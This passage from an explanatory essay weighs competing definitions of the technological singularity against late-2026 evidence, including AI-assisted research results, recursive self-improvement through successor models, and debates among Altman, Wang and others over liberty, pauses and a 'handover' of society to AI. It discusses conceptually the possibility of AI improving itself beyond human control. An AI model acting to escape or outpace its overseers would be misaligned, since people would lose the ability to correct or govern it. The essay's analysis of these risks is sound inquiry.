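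Both replies are fair, but LeCun's comparison is mostly about how much experience a learner needs. A system that needs huge amounts of data to learn will have trouble wherever data are scarce, which may include parts of scientific research. His objection counts against Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived, because a superintelligence must excel in nearly every field. It counts much less against a feedback loop in AI research, which takes place mostly on computers.

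If we could glide over an event horizon unnoticed, as in Bostrom's image, then the lack of a noticeable change doesn't refute Altman's claim, but that possibility isn't evidence for the claim either. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon is, whereas Altman hasn't identified which step is irreversible.

### Does a model have to change itself?

Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but says that today's models can't keep learning. He compares using one to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they normally stay the same afterwards however much people use the model. Someone could conclude that no model improves itself and that recursive self-improvement therefore hasn't started.

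That test seems too strict. In Good's argument, the machine designs better machines and doesn't have to alter itself. If one version of Claude helps engineers train a better version, which helps them train the next, there is a loop even though no version changes its own weights. Altman took a similar view in "The Gentle Singularity", calling AI's contribution to AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

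But helping to build a successor is too easy a test. Crowcroft points out that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and in computing since the first compilers. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and programmers have long used one version of a compiler to build the next. This did not lead to an intelligence explosion, because people still had to think of nearly all the improvements. Crowcroft accepts that AI is slowly approaching the point where most improvements to AI come from using AI.

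The important questions are how much each round of improvement adds and how long it takes. A loop that runs through successor models has to wait for each one to finish training. A model capable of continual learning could improve as it worked, before its successor was ready, which would shorten Ord's generation time. The loop doesn't require continual learning, the ability Bostrom finds missing, but it is probably slower without it. The companies' measures of automated research don't yet establish that each round adds enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

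### The definitions and the evidence

This is how the main definitions compare with the evidence available in early December 2026:

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Break in human affairs (Ulam) | Companies have blamed AI for thousands of job cuts, but some are hiring again. Courts, schools and elections carry on. | **Unmet**, because human affairs as we know them have continued |
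| Intelligence explosion (Good) | AI helps to build its successors, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. | **Unmet**, because AI doesn't surpass people at every intellectual activity, and nobody has shown that the acceleration sustains itself |
| Limit to prediction (Vinge) | Some forecasts have held up, including Altman's that AI would produce new insights by 2026. | **Undecidable**, because Vinge's limit applies once superhuman minds exist, and he didn't specify how bad forecasts have to become |
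| Accelerating curve (Kurzweil) | Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially. | **Met**, but this was also true decades ago |
| Merger of people with machines (Kurzweil) | A small number of patients control computers through brain implants. | **Unmet**, because the implants restore lost abilities and don't multiply intelligence |
| Infinite growth | Von Foerster's date for an infinite population, 13 November, passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. | **Unmet**, because every quantity that anyone has measured is still finite |

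The evidence meets only the definition of the singularity as accelerating technological change, and that definition can't support the claim that the singularity has just begun. Kurzweil required more than acceleration, and the world hasn't reached the level of computing power he expected around 2045.

The verdict on Good's intelligence explosion is the most likely to change. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng argued in The Observer that the proof isn't really mathematics, just as flying a helicopter to the top of Everest isn't mountaineering. Her objection matters to people who do mathematics in order to understand it, but it doesn't affect Good's argument, which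 depends only on what machines can achieve, however they do it.

*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) bases its case on the number of results that appeared in one week of November. Besides the Riemann proof, Bauschard lists rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, which Anthropic and OpenAI posted five hours apart, and a proposal about quantum gravity that a physicist developed with GPT-6 Astra. He also cites a historian who used an OpenAI model to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. Bauschard says that several of the claims need caution. Even if they all hold up, the list leaves out that week's failures, and it shows fast progress in research without showing that AI is speeding up its own development.

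People can also agree on a definition and still disagree about whether AI meets it. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that two South African experts accepted the same test in August but reached different verdicts. This could easily happen when the test is self-sustaining acceleration, because much of the evidence is figures that companies choose to publish, and some readers trust those figures more than others do.

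### Liberty, or a handover to machines

Altman used his podcast appearance to argue against his competitors. According to The Indian Express, he said the current fight was over whether the world was heading for "AI authoritarianism or liberty". He feared that people would respond to real safety and economic problems by choosing one model, or the company behind it, as "the machine god". He said OpenAI would instead put AI in people's hands, even if the result was a little messy, because humanity had lost in the long run every time it traded liberty for safety.

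That is too strong. People have given up the freedom to fly an aircraft without a licence, for example, and few want it back. The choice he presents also leaves out most of the plans others have proposed, such as outside evaluators, shared standards and waiting periods, which would restrict every company without putting one in charge. And a company that decides who may use its models and when to withdraw them keeps a great deal of power, however many customers it has. Still, his worry about the concentration of power is reasonable, and MacAskill and Moorhouse share it.

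Saying that the singularity has begun makes the choice sound urgent, but it doesn't support Altman's side. If AI were about to improve itself beyond anyone's control, giving more people access to it might make matters worse. If AI stays controllable, the main question is who controls it, as Altman says, but that question would be just as important without a singularity.

Alexandr Wang, who helped write the strategy of deterrence by sabotage and is now Meta's chief AI officer, drew a more worried conclusion from the Riemann proof. In a post on 22 November, he wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. Mint reports that Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, thought many physicists would consider the atomic bomb a "homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis. In his view, raw intelligence was no longer the main obstacle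 to AI surpassing people in other fields, but AI still needed specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments.

Those remaining obstacles could be large, because a biologist may wait months for an experiment's results and an economist may never get a clear answer. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do when it can check its work quickly, but weaker evidence of what it can do in other kinds of work.

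Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," according to Common Dreams. He wanted technology that gives all people more agency, and thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to force it to. Fithian wanted to stop the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded to the post by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

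The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and saw the danger in the people who control the software. She, Altman and Wang disagree about whether a singularity has begun, but each fears that ordinary people will lose control, whether to an authoritarian elite, a single company or machines.

Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted by The Week, sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. But he thinks AI already raises the questions that a true singularity would force people to face about who controls the systems, who benefits and where people should have the final word. He suggests that business owners start by finding out what their systems can do today without supervision, and what evidence would show that those abilities were growing faster than their controls.
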